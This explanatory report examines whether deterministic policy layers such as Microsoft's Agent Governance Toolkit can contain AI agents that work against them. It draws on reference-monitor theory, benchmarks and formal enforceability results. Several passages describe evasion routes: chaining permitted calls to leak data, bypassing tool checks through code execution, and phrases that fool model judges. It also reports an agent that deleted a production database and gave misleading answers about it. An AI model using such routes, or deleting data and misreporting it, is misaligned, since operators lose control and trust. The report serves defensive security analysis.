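# Can external rule enforcement contain an AI agent that is trying to subvert it?

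## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as file access, email, code execution or payments. Suppose a retailer uses an agent that can query the customer database and send emails to answer customer complaints. To do either, the agent issues a tool call, a request that names the tool and supplies its arguments. The arguments for an email are the recipient, the subject and the body.

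The retailer can place a policy layer between the request and its execution. This software runs outside the model, checks each proposed action against written rules, and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for approval. The rules might let the agent read only the record of the customer who complained and write only to the address on that record, and might require a supervisor's approval for any attachment. Such rules are deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same decision, and they involve no model judgment. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The checker suspends the call, works out what state the system would be in afterwards, and tests that state against the policy. It then either executes the call or discards it and returns an explanation to the agent.

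External enforcement is appealing because a policy layer can block an email that would send customer data to strangers, even when the model ignores its instructions not to send it. It is less clear how much protection remains when the agent is working against the rules.

### The claim in its strong and weak forms

The strong form of the claim is that deterministic rules handle rogue agents. The term "rogue agents" comes from the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an online community that publishes guidance on software security. OWASP released the list in December 2025, after drawing it up with more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). Rogue agents are the tenth entry, and the others include goal hijacking, tool misuse and cascading failures. The launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz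 and Del Rosario, 2025), characterises rogue agents by "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action".

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes an open-source policy layer as the first to "address all 10 OWASP agentic AI risks with deterministic, sub-millisecond policy enforcement". The trade site Cloud Wars paraphrased the company's position more strongly, saying that other safeguards are only requests for good behaviour, while the toolkit makes an agent "incapable of misbehaving".

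In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the model itself as the adversary. They assume that it may be misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend), that it knows every rule and how the checker works, and that it can split a forbidden plan into innocent-looking steps. Their checker translates each action into logical constraints and blocks any that contradict a fixed set of safety axioms. They report no successful attacks and no false alarms in two test scenarios, a multi-step financial transfer and an attempt to move data out of a company. The security guarantee holds only if the adversary cannot bypass the checker, alter it or rewrite the axioms.

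The weak form is that rules are one necessary layer among several. Microsoft also accepts this in the same announcement, writing that "no security layer is a silver bullet" and that ongoing monitoring remains essential. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends treating a model much like an untrusted insider, with access control alongside anomaly detection, logging and auditing. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares AI agents with operating systems, calls checks outside the model "necessary but not sufficient".

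An operator who accepts the strong form can reasonably give an agent wide access and rely on the rules. Under the weak form, the operator also has to pay for people or systems to monitor how the agent uses its access.

### Agents that err, are hijacked, or subvert

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for different agents.

An agent can simply make a mistake. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give the example of an agent that accidentally includes confidential files when helping an employee email contracts to a vendor.

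A hijacked agent is one that an outsider has misdirected, typically through instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes an email containing a hidden instruction to send out the whole conversation and its earlier attachments. When the recipient later asks an assistant to summarise the thread, the assistant follows the instruction.

A subversive agent itself pursues an aim its operator would forbid, and takes the controls into account when choosing its actions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for a closely related case, in which training has produced a wrong goal and there is no outside adversary. The survey reserves the term for agents that behave correctly under evaluation, so its claim that no evaluation before deployment can detect them is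 true by definition. Evaluation might well reveal a wrong goal in a real model before deployment.

The OWASP entry on rogue agents covers more than subversion. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, traces rogue behaviour to repeated injections, behavioural drift or compromised components. His example is an agent on the coding platform Replit that invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. Nothing in his account indicates that the agent planned to get around a control. A product could therefore stop many of the agents OWASP calls rogue and still fail to stop those that try to subvert its controls.

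The distinction between erring, hijacked and subversive agents doesn't matter for calls that the policy forbids, because a policy layer judges the call and ignores the motive. A blocked email stays blocked whatever led the agent to send it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) makes no assumptions about the model's reasoning in its threat model, so the agent may misunderstand the task, follow an injected instruction or attempt arbitrary actions. But the paper's guarantee doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits, and for these the motive matters a great deal. An erring agent takes such an action by accident, and a hijacked agent takes one if the attacker has thought of it. A subversive agent that knows the rules has reason to look for such actions every time.

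A model can attempt an attacker's action far more often than the action gets through. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested an agent much like the retailer's on 13 tasks with 12 tools, including database queries and email, and placed policy checkers of increasing strictness behind the model. With the strictest checker, which ties every permission to the user's task, two small open-weights models attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attack episodes, and the checker let through 1.3% and 7.7%, respectively. These are good results against hijacking, though the attacks were fixed in advance.

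The next simulations used attackers that adapt, and they revealed a difference between the naive and hardened argument checkers that fixed attacks had not. Each checker had let about 15% of single disguised attacks succeed. When the attacker could vary its arguments, remember which variants had failed and try up to 25 times, the naive checker failed in 85% of campaigns and the hardened one in 31%.

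The simulation also included a fully compromised model, one that always obeys the attacker and tries every attack available. The strictest checker stopped all severe actions, but 23% of episodes still ended with some unauthorised effect. The model could misuse actions the rules allowed, for example by writing a false report to a permitted file or putting a fraudulent link in a permitted email. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that more checking of arguments cannot reduce these effects. They put the average harm at only 0.69 out of 10, but the score depends only on the tool used, so a false report scores 3 however much damage it does. The compromised model also worked from a fixed library of attacks, and an agent able to devise its own would not have this limit.

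The problem is older than AI. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) observed that commercial designers had assumed a benign environment, so their systems' controls were "there to contain accidents or errors". He was also sceptical of penetration tests, in which a hired team tries to break in. If the team fails, he argued, the only proper conclusion is that the system's security is unknown.

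### The reference monitor and least privilege

Anderson's report also introduced the standard by which researchers still judge policy layers. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Keeping outsiders away would not stop a malicious user with legitimate access, so the defence had to sit where the machine ran each user's programs. The report proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of authorised types of access. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, resources along the top, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

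Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. It must always be invoked, with no route to a resource that avoids it.
3. It must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely.

Each can fail in the retailer's system. If the agent's file tool can reach the folder that holds the rules, the agent can rewrite them. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on policy engines for agents, says that an adversary-controlled policy "is equivalent to no policy at all". If the agent can also run code, it may be able to send mail without using the email tool, which would bypass the check on that tool. One of Anderson's own examples, an operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too large to verify. A language model used as the checker is also hard to verify, and the agent may be able to manipulate it. *Ring-0 by Default* points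 out that such a monitor sits outside the agent but still reads the text of the action it judges, so manipulative wording can reach it.

All three requirements concern the checker, not the quality of the rules, so a perfect reference monitor will still enforce carelessly written rules. The formal guarantee of Wu and colleagues has the same limit. It keeps the agent out of every state that violates the axioms, but it does not cover harms that no axiom describes.

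The main principle for writing the list well is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) applies this principle to agents just as it does to employee accounts, so an agent's access must not exceed its role and purpose. The retailer's agent would therefore get one customer's record instead of the whole database. Narrow access reduces the damage an agent can do but cannot eliminate it while the agent still has a job. An agent that answers complaints must read some of a customer's information and write a reply, which may be false.

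### Insiders, indicators and monitoring

Organisations have long faced this difficulty with their own staff. An insider is someone with legitimate access who uses it against the organisation that granted it. Official definitions are wider. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cites the US National Insider Threat Task Force's definition, which includes people who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". The narrower sense, which leaves out people who are merely careless, is more useful for a comparison with subversive agents.

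An indicator is an observable sign that someone may be an insider threat. It can be technical, such as a bulk download at an odd hour, or behavioural, such as unexplained wealth. Monitoring means watching actions and their context for signs of harm. Unlike the policy layer, it can flag actions that the rules allow. If the retailer's agent opens 400 customer records on a day with ten complaints, each lookup may satisfy the rules while the total makes no sense. A rule could cap the number of lookups, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand. The trade publication SC Media, reporting on the OWASP list, notes that rogue agents may behave deceptively while their individual actions appear legitimate.

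A monitoring system's false alarm rate is the share of harmless people or actions that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful ones that it fails to flag. Even a correct alarm may come late, so time to detection, which is the time between the first harmful act and its discovery, also matters.

Human insiders are a useful comparison because they combine features that most tests of policy layers leave out. They have real access to important systems. They know the controls, often because they work with them daily, and they adapt when the controls change. The memorandum by Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people. Their evidence, much of it from research settings, does not fully support this claim, and they caution that misbehaviour in controlled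 adversarial tests need not carry over to deployment. The comparison needs only the weaker claim that enforcing a rule poses much the same problem whenever the party it constrains is authorised, well informed and looking for a way around it.

The analogy has limits. An AI agent has no debts, travel or colleagues for an investigator to ask about, and it can work much faster than any employee and in many copies at once. But its operator can record everything it does and restrict its tools far more tightly than an employer could restrict an employee.

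Four questions make the human and AI cases comparable:

1. Which rules were in force?
2. Did the conduct break them?
3. What exposed it?
4. How long did that take?

The wording of the first is deliberate, because someone who knows the facts of a case can nearly always write a rule that would have stopped it. That is little evidence that anyone would have written the rule in time. If the conduct broke a rule that software could have enforced, the case supports the strong claim. If the insider stayed within their permissions, stricter enforcement of the same rules would have changed nothing, and the argument for monitoring depends on what exposed the conduct and how soon.

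Well-documented cases are also a skewed sample. Insiders whom a control stopped at the first attempt seldom become famous, so the record may understate what rules achieve. It also omits insiders who were never caught, which makes the methods that caught the others look more effective than they are.

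## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and its zero-violation result

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released as open-source software in April 2026, is the most prominent product behind the strong claim. It has seven packages, of which the policy engine matters most here. Others give agents identities, restrict what a running agent can do and track its reliability.

### One tool call, from request to log

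Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that gives an agent a list of tools and carries its requests to them. In a post for developers, Microsoft points out that the protocol has no built-in step for deciding whether an agent may make a given call. The toolkit adds one. If the retailer's agent wants to email a customer, the sequence runs as follows:

1. Before the agent sees any tool, the toolkit scans the tool descriptions for hidden instructions and for names that imitate trusted tools.
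2. The model picks the email tool and fills in the recipient, subject and body. The toolkit intercepts this request before it reaches the tool.
3. The policy engine compares the request with the written rules and decides to allow it, deny it or require approval.
4. If the engine allows the call, the tool runs. The toolkit then inspects the tool's response for planted instructions or leaked data before the model receives it.
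5. The toolkit adds the attempt and the decision to a log that accepts new entries but no edits. A cryptographic link ties each entry to the one before, so later tampering is detectable.

The project's README, its introductory page, includes a sample policy. In plain form it reads:

- If the tool is `execute_code` or `delete_file`, deny the call.
- Otherwise, allow it.

This policy allows web searches and blocks file deletions, whatever the model's reasoning. The rule checks only the tool's name, but rules can also check arguments. Microsoft's example rule for an email agent blocks any message addressed to someone outside the organisation.

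The sample policy forbids two tools and allows everything else, including tools its author never considered. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* warns that this kind of rule won't block a tool registered under an unexpected name. The toolkit also has a strict mode, which denies any action that the rules don't explicitly allow. Strict mode is much closer to least privilege, but the operator has to list everything the agent legitimately needs.

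### The parts aimed at rogue agents

The launch announcement lists privilege rings, trust scores and a kill switch as defenses against rogue agents. The four rings are modeled on the privilege levels of a computer processor, which reserve the most powerful operations for the core of the operating system. Agents with simpler tasks get fewer powers. Each agent also has a trust score between 0 and 1,000, which falls when the agent violates a rule and can recover when it complies. The kill switch immediately terminates an agent that breaks the rules.

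The rings limit the damage any agent can do, whatever its aims. The trust score is less useful against subversion because it depends on violations, so an agent that does harm through allowed calls will not lose trust. An agent that has lost trust by probing the rules could regain it by behaving well for a while.

The kill switch also depends on something noticing the problem, and it may be triggered too late. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* considers an agent that has already delegated tasks to other agents and handed out access keys. Terminating the original agent doesn't stop the others.

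The toolkit does include some monitoring. Its threat model lists detection of failures that spread from one agent to another as a defence against rogue behaviour, and alerts on unusual transfers as a defence against data theft. These functions look for suspicious patterns, so they can miss harm and raise false alarms. The word "deterministic" in Microsoft's headline claim therefore describes the policy engine better than the full set of defences against rogue agents.

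### The test behind the 0%

To justify the toolkit, Microsoft reports in the README that safety based on prompts (written instructions to the model) had a 26.67% violation rate in adversarial testing, compared with 0.00% for the toolkit.

The test used 60 prompts in four groups of 15. One group contained openly destructive commands, such as deleting a database table. Another contained attempts to override the agent's instructions, for example with fake system messages. A third used social engineering, such as impersonating an administrator or the chief technology officer. The fourth contained legitimate requests, mostly to read data, to test whether the controls blocked too much.

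The 26.67% figure represents 12 violations out of 45 adversarial prompts. Although 16 out of 60 gives the same percentage, Microsoft's *Benchmark*, the documentation for the test, reports 12 violations.

Microsoft names no model because the baseline only "simulates an LLM" that has received a safety prompt. According to the documentation, this simulation catches about 80% of the direct commands and about 30% of the attempts to override instructions. Those two rates alone imply 13 or 14 misses, close to the 12 that Microsoft recorded across all three adversarial groups. The average response time of 0.02 milliseconds also rules out a real language model, which takes about a second according to the README. The 26.67% violation rate therefore mostly reflects what the developers assumed about prompt-based safety, not how often a real model breaks its rules.

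A different problem with the 0% is that the protected agent could run only database queries that read data, and could open files in only one folder. It answered any other request with "NULL". The hypothesis was that the software would block every action prohibited by its own rules. The test counted a violation when a prohibited action, such as deleting data, got through, so an agent that could only read data would naturally pass.

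The result shows that the rules fired as written, which is worth checking because software has bugs, but not that the allowed actions were safe. The same figures appear in the documentation for *Agent Control Plane*, an earlier package by the toolkit's creator, Imran Siddique. That documentation also includes an example of a valid request in which the read-only agent retrieves every row of a table of users. If the retailer's agent retrieved every customer's record in the same way, the test would count it as a correct decision.

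The sample is also small. Suppose the 45 adversarial prompts were a random sample of all attacks, and the checker failed on a fraction *p* of all attacks. The chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)^45, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 6.4%. At the 95% confidence level, zero failures are therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one attack in 16. The test also found no false alarms among the 15 legitimate requests, but by the same calculation the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 18%.

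Even these bounds are generous, since the developers chose the prompts and a subversive agent wouldn't pick its actions at random. Every attack in the test also came from the text of a request, so the test covered malicious users and hijacking but not an agent pursuing its own aim.

### Better evidence that rules help

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a later test of a running agent, a bank support demonstration that had to verify authorisation before reading or changing the records of sensitive customers. On 72 test prompts, the agent violated this requirement 8% of the time. A defensive prompt reduced the rate to 6%, and a deterministic rule reduced it to 0%. None of the three versions mishandled legitimate requests. Microsoft presents the numbers as an illustration, not an estimate for real deployments.

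The original 8% arose because the agent's existing authorisation check, though correct and well tested, covered only deposit accounts. Developers had later added loans, brokerage and client records without connecting them to the check. The new rule fixed this by checking the customer's risk category, which every service reported in the same form.

The same agent was also vulnerable to pressure from users who claimed authority they had not proved. Microsoft could not fix this with a rule because no data field separated these users' requests from legitimate ones, so it used a classifier, a model that judges the request. On 120 new cases, the classifier and a stricter prompt each eliminated the violations Microsoft was looking for, but the stricter prompt mishandled 47% of legitimate requests, compared with 27% for both the classifier and the original agent.

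*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, July 2026) provides the best independent evidence. It used a benchmark that simulates an airline, where an agent handles customer requests under a written policy that the tools don't enforce. If the agent tries to cancel a booking that the policy forbids it to cancel, the tool cancels it and returns no error. For GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive model, 78% of failures were silent in this way.

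The researchers added four checks they call gates. Before the agent changed a record, a gate read the database and compared the proposed change with one rule from the policy. The gates checked that a booking was eligible for cancellation, that a baggage change followed the allowance, that the number of passengers stayed the same, and that the agent had read a record before editing it. When a gate blocked a change, it gave the agent a reason, and the agent could try something else.

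Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task produced nearly the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The improvement was concentrated in the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something. The success rate on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks on all five attempts with gates, up from 8% without them.

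Here, blocking a forbidden change made the agent both safer and more useful, because the change would have ruined the task anyway. The stronger GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, although the researchers ran that test only once and treat the result as suggestive.

The gates varied widely in accuracy. In a wider audit, the cancellation gate was right about all 161 changes it blocked, while the baggage gate was right about only two of 42. Both were deterministic, so the baggage gate made the same mistakes consistently. The researchers wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on a single set of tasks, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other settings. Gates added nothing where tools already enforced their own rules, as in a simulated shop.

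One airline task shows the main advantage of a rule over a prompt. The customer lies to the agent to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Without the gate, versions of the agent handled this correctly at most once in 16 attempts. With it, they succeeded in all 16, because the gate checked the booking record instead of relying on what the customer said.

Prompts have no such immunity to persuasion. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a month in which people made more than two million attempts to make agents break their policies. They succeeded about 60,000 times and defeated every agent. This supports Microsoft's argument against relying on prompts much more strongly than the simulated 26.67% does.

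Checking rules also takes little time. In Microsoft's measurements, the policy engine typically takes 0.012 milliseconds to check one rule and 0.029 milliseconds to check 100. Messages between agents on different machines can add 5 to 50 milliseconds, mostly from cryptography and network delays, but this is still short compared with a model's response time. The same request always produces the same decision, so an auditor can replay a disputed call and see which rule applied.

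### Two allowed calls that leak a customer list

The best counterexample to the strong claim comes from Microsoft's own *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, which describes a policy that lets an agent both read a database and send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

The agent first asks to read the customer list. The policy allows database reads, so the engine approves the call and logs it. The agent then asks to post the list to a public Slack channel. The policy allows Slack messages, so the engine approves and logs this call too. The list is now public, but the agent has broken no rule and the log contains two routine entries.

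The engine misses the leak because it checks each call separately, without relating the message to the earlier read. Microsoft suggests several partial remedies. The operator can block messages that contain recognisable personal data, such as text in the format of a phone number. This would probably stop an agent that posts the list by mistake, but a subversive agent could spell the numbers out in words. The operator can also cap the number of tool calls, but this leak needs only two.

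The retailer could prevent this leak with a narrower rule that allows posts only to private channels. But it would then have to consider every other combination of tools. An agent with 12 tools has 132 ordered pairs of different tools, not counting longer sequences. Rule engines that track sequences can catch some of these combinations if someone has specified what to look for.

In a variant of the example, an agent finds a confidential personnel document through a search tool and posts a summary of it on Slack. A filter for personal data may miss the summary because it need not repeat any of the document's wording.

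These leaks don't require a hostile agent. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) studied data leakage in 12 realistic tasks with no attacker, reasoning that an agent can expose sensitive information while answering a harmless request.

### Other stated limits, and what has changed since

Several of the toolkit's other limits correspond to Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. One requirement is that programs must have no route around the checker. If a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load any policies, the engine allows every action, and the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". Loaded policies can also fail. Microsoft gives the example of a typing error that silently disables every rule that denies something. The toolkit does block calls when the engine crashes while evaluating a policy, and it includes commands that check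 whether rules are in force.

Anderson also required the checker to be tamper-proof. The toolkit is application middleware, a layer inside the software that runs the agent. According to the README, the policy engine and the agents "run in the same process", so no operating-system barrier separates them. An agent that can execute arbitrary code in that process might be able to alter the engine or call a tool without going through it. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) criticises the toolkit and several similar products on these grounds, though it promotes a rival design and finds that no other system meets all its criteria. Microsoft recommends running each agent in its own container, a sealed environment on the host machine. This limits what the agent can reach outside the container, but the engine is still inside with the agent.

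Credentials are another weak point. An agent may receive an email access token for one task and keep it during the next, unrelated task. The toolkit does not track these tokens or revoke them between tasks, so an agent that gets around the policy engine could use every token it has collected.

The log records what the agent attempted and whether the engine allowed it, but does not verify what happened afterwards. Microsoft gives the example of a web service that reports success while returning outdated data. This matters most to an investigator when an allowed call has an unexpected effect. The developer post describes the log as covering "execution outcome", which is more than the limitations document supports.

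Microsoft wrote the limitations document before version 4.0, and some of the gaps have since narrowed. The package index PyPI (2026) dates version 4.0.0 of the toolkit's command-line package to 30 May 2026. Earlier that month, Microsoft (2026) described a feature that has an agent declare its intended actions in advance and lets the toolkit block departures from that plan. This helps when an outsider hijacks the agent mid-task. It helps less against a subversive agent, which can declare a database read and a Slack message from the start if the policy allows both.

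In June, Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Control Specification, a standard way to write such policies, which the company plans to adopt as the toolkit's policy language. The specification defines eight points at which rules can apply, from the agent's start-up to its shutdown. A rule can also depend on earlier tool calls and the sensitivity of the data the agent has seen, so an operator could forbid Slack messages once the agent has read the customer list. The engine itself still keeps no history, so the surrounding software must supply it.

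The threat model lists risks that would remain even then. A policy can be valid but too permissive, a tool can behave unsafely within its allowed scope, and a person under time pressure can approve something dangerous. Microsoft's caveat that "defense in depth and ongoing monitoring remain essential" therefore still applies. In the Slack example, the log would show both calls, but someone would still have to notice that an agent had copied a customer list into a public channel.

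## What a rule checker can enforce in principle

An engine that keeps a record of earlier calls could have stopped the Slack leak. How far such improvements can go depends on what the best possible checker could enforce.

### Safety properties

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows what a checker can enforce in principle if it watches a program run and stops it before it breaks a policy. Reference monitors and firewalls are examples. Such a checker has information about every step the program has taken so far, but not about what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances.

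Schneider represents a run as a sequence of steps and shows that such a checker can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

1. The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can put it right.
3. Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three is a safety property, a term from the theory of program verification for a requirement that some specified bad thing never happens. More formally, if *P* is the set of permitted runs, every run outside *P* has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can turn into a permitted run.

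A rule checker can enforce a policy that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The checker only has to track whether the program has read a file and, once it has, block any attempt to send. The rule against sending Slack messages after reading the customer list has this form.

No such checker can enforce a policy that a customer who pays must eventually receive the service. Suppose the customer has paid and the seller has delivered nothing. However long the customer has waited, the seller might still deliver at the next step, so the checker can never declare a violation. Once the customer pays, the checker can forbid the seller from doing anything except deliver, but the seller can comply by doing nothing.

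Adding a deadline would turn the requirement into a safety property, because a violation would then occur at a definite time. A rule with a deadline may still not be enforceable. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The checker cannot prevent a violation by stopping the program, because time keeps passing.

Policies about information flow fail for a different reason. Suppose the retailer wants its agent's replies to reveal nothing about a customer's credit rating. Whether a reply reveals the rating depends on what the agent would have written if the rating had been different, which a checker cannot determine from the record of a single run. A checker can enforce a stricter rule instead. In the extreme case, it can enforce any safety policy by forbidding everything. A less extreme rule would forbid the agent to write to anyone after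 it has read the rating, but this would also block replies that have nothing to do with credit.

Even the simple rule about files and messages depends on how its author defines the terms. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the author has to identify them all.

### Three rules for an email and payments assistant

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends this theory to AI agents. The running example is an assistant that can send emails and transfer money under three policies:

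- **Privacy rule:** never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- **Transfer cap:** never let the total sent to any one recipient in a day exceed a limit.
- **Revocation rule:** send nothing after the user has revoked access.

Emails and payments are hard to undo, so Ray's checker, called a gate, decides whether to allow each action before it happens. The gate should be sound, meaning that no sequence of proposed actions can lead to a violation, and transparent, meaning that it never interferes with a run that complies. It needs both properties because a gate could be sound just by blocking everything, or transparent just by allowing everything.

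Theorem 1 identifies the policies for which a deterministic gate can be both. They are the safety properties whose unbroken histories the gate can recognise with the memory and tests it has. In symbols, for any policy *P* that permits at least one run:

*P* is enforceable ⇔ *P* is a safety property and Good(*P*) ∈ RA[*T*; Π]

Good(*P*) is the set of finite histories that have not yet broken the policy. RA[*T*; Π] is the class of such sets that the gate can recognise using finitely many states, some stored data and counters. *T* stands for the tests the gate can run, such as whether a total is below 1,000. Π stands for yes-or-no facts that the gate receives from outside and takes as true, such as "this text contains personal data".

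In one direction, the proof constructs a gate that tracks the history and blocks any action that would take the history outside Good(*P*). The other direction is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a gate enforces a policy that is not a safety property. Then some forbidden run has the property that each of its finite openings is also the opening of some permitted run. The gate must allow the next action at each step, because the run so far could still turn out to be a permitted one. It therefore allows the entire forbidden run, so it is not sound.

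Ray illustrates this with a policy that every payment must have a later confirmation. The gate has to allow the payment, because a confirmation may follow. If none does, the money has already been sent. An operator could instead require confirmation before the payment, which is a safety property but a different policy.

A gate can check the transfer cap and the revocation rule exactly, without anyone interpreting what the assistant writes. For the cap, it keeps a running total for each recipient and day and compares it with the limit, which requires a trustworthy clock. If the limit is $1,000 and the assistant has already sent someone $700 that day, the gate allows a further $300 but blocks $301. The revocation rule needs one flag, which the gate sets when the user revokes access.

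The privacy rule requires a judgment about meaning. Looking up the recipient on a list is as exact as checking the cap, but deciding whether a text contains personal data is not. A pattern can find a phone number but would miss an email about "the surgeon in Leeds who returned a pram on Friday", which may identify someone without a name or number. Theorem 1 covers the privacy rule only if Π supplies the correct answer every time. In practice, a model or other classifier has to supply that answer, and it will sometimes be wrong.

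A rule can be exact and still leave a gap. An assistant that sends $1,000 to each of 50 recipients complies with the transfer cap as Ray writes it. A second counter for the overall total would close the gap, if someone thought to add it. Software can't always find such mistakes. Ray proves that no program can always determine whether a set of rules will ever block anything if the rule language has two counters that can rise and fall and that rules can test for zero. Languages whose counters only rise avoid this problem and are sufficient for caps and revocation.

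### The price of a fallible judge

Suppose a judge gives each email a risk score, and the gate blocks every email whose score reaches a threshold. A miss is a violating email that the gate allows, and a false alarm is a harmless email that it blocks, so Ray calls the false alarm rate the false-block rate. A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false blocks.

Theorem 2 establishes a lowest achievable false-block rate, roc(β), for any miss rate β. This rate depends on the information available to the judge, and no cleverer rule or combination of judges can do better with the same information. The theorem applies to a single decision about cases that do not change in response to the gate.

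One of Ray's simulated judges gives harmless actions an average score of 0 and violating ones 2.5. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The judge is good, scoring a random violation above a random harmless action about 96% of the time, but the two curves still overlap, which creates the trade-off. The last column below assumes that an agent attempts 20 violating emails and that the judge's errors on them are independent.

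| Miss rate | False-block rate | Chance that at least one of 20 violations gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 88% |
| 5% | 20% | 64% |
| 1% | 43% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 72% | 2% |

A 5% miss rate may be tolerable for occasional mistakes, but it gives little protection against an agent that keeps trying. If the agent tries 20 times, the operator has to block almost three-quarters of harmless emails to reduce the overall risk to 2%.

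Ray also tested 23 real models as judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures how well agents resist hijacking. The judges scored a malicious instruction above a legitimate one between 66% and 86% of the time. With a threshold set to miss at most 10% of malicious instructions, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1% but blocked 78% of the legitimate ones. With a 5% target, every judge blocked everything, because there were too few malicious examples to certify such a low miss rate. The judges saw only the instruction, so a deployed judge, which would also see the context, might do considerably better.

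Ray found similar results in a live test that put gates in front of a small agent and ran 949 attacks in each condition. A strict gate cut the attacks' success rate from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of all calls, and the agent's success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 25% to 18%. A lighter gate blocked 12% of calls, and the attacks' success rate was 3.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, the strict gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five attacks succeeded only with the gate in place. Blocking an action changes what the agent does next, so a gate's accuracy on recorded actions doesn't determine how safe the agent will be in use.

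Turning a score into a yes or no also discards information. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give an example in which an agent's request draws on two messages that a classifier rates as 45% and 25% likely to contain company secrets. With a threshold of 50%, a deterministic rule treats both messages as harmless and allows the request. But if the two probabilities are independent, the chance that at least one message is sensitive is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 59%. Their checker instead calculates an upper limit on the combined risk, here 70%, which holds whether or not the probabilities are independent. They assume, but do not test, that an attacker cannot influence how often the classifier fails.

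Ray examines what happens without this assumption. An operator would normally calibrate a gate by collecting known violations and choosing a threshold that catches nearly all of them. To keep the risk over a task of *H* actions below δ, the gate may miss at most δ/*H* of violations at each action. For a 5% risk over 20 actions, the limit is 0.25%. The guarantee holds on average if violations in real use are like draws from the same pool as the examples.

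An adversary who controls some of what the judge reads can break this resemblance. Ray considers one who can alter the text by a limited amount ρ, for example by inserting a few words, while the action itself stays the same. If such changes can raise the miss rate by at most η̄(ρ), then Theorem 5 gives:

Risk over the whole task ≤ min{1, δ + *H* × η̄(ρ)}

In the example, adding three percentage points to the miss rate raises the bound from 5% to 65%, and adding five raises it to 100%, which guarantees nothing. The operator can compensate with a stricter threshold, but only after establishing that the adversary can add less than 0.25 points to the miss rate.

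Real judges are far more vulnerable than that. Ray inserted one fixed phrase of about a dozen words, stating that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested. The worst case could be higher, since Ray chose the phrase in advance. A subversive agent would also have more freedom than the adversary in the theorem, because it writes the email itself and can choose the harmful version that looks most innocent.

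### Engines that track where data came from

Tracking where data came from can replace some of these judgments. For an email, the system can check whether the agent read any personal data before writing it, instead of judging whether the email contains any.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, published in February 2026, introduces a rule-enforcement engine called FORGE. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, and links each event to the later events it may have influenced. The operator writes rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. One rule blocks an external email if it depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data.

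In the paper's worked example, an agent reads a vendor's document containing a hidden instruction, then reads a confidential file and tries to email someone outside the company. The policy permits each read, but the graph links both files to the email, so FORGE blocks it. Whoever wrote the rule didn't have to foresee the data's route, because influence passes along a chain of any length.

FORGE can't detect which parts of a model's input influenced a message, so it treats each message as depending on all the input the model had at the time. This avoids missing a dependency but blocks some harmless actions. FORGE formally guarantees that an action never runs if the rules deny it, provided that it intercepts every relevant action and accurately records events and the dependencies between them.

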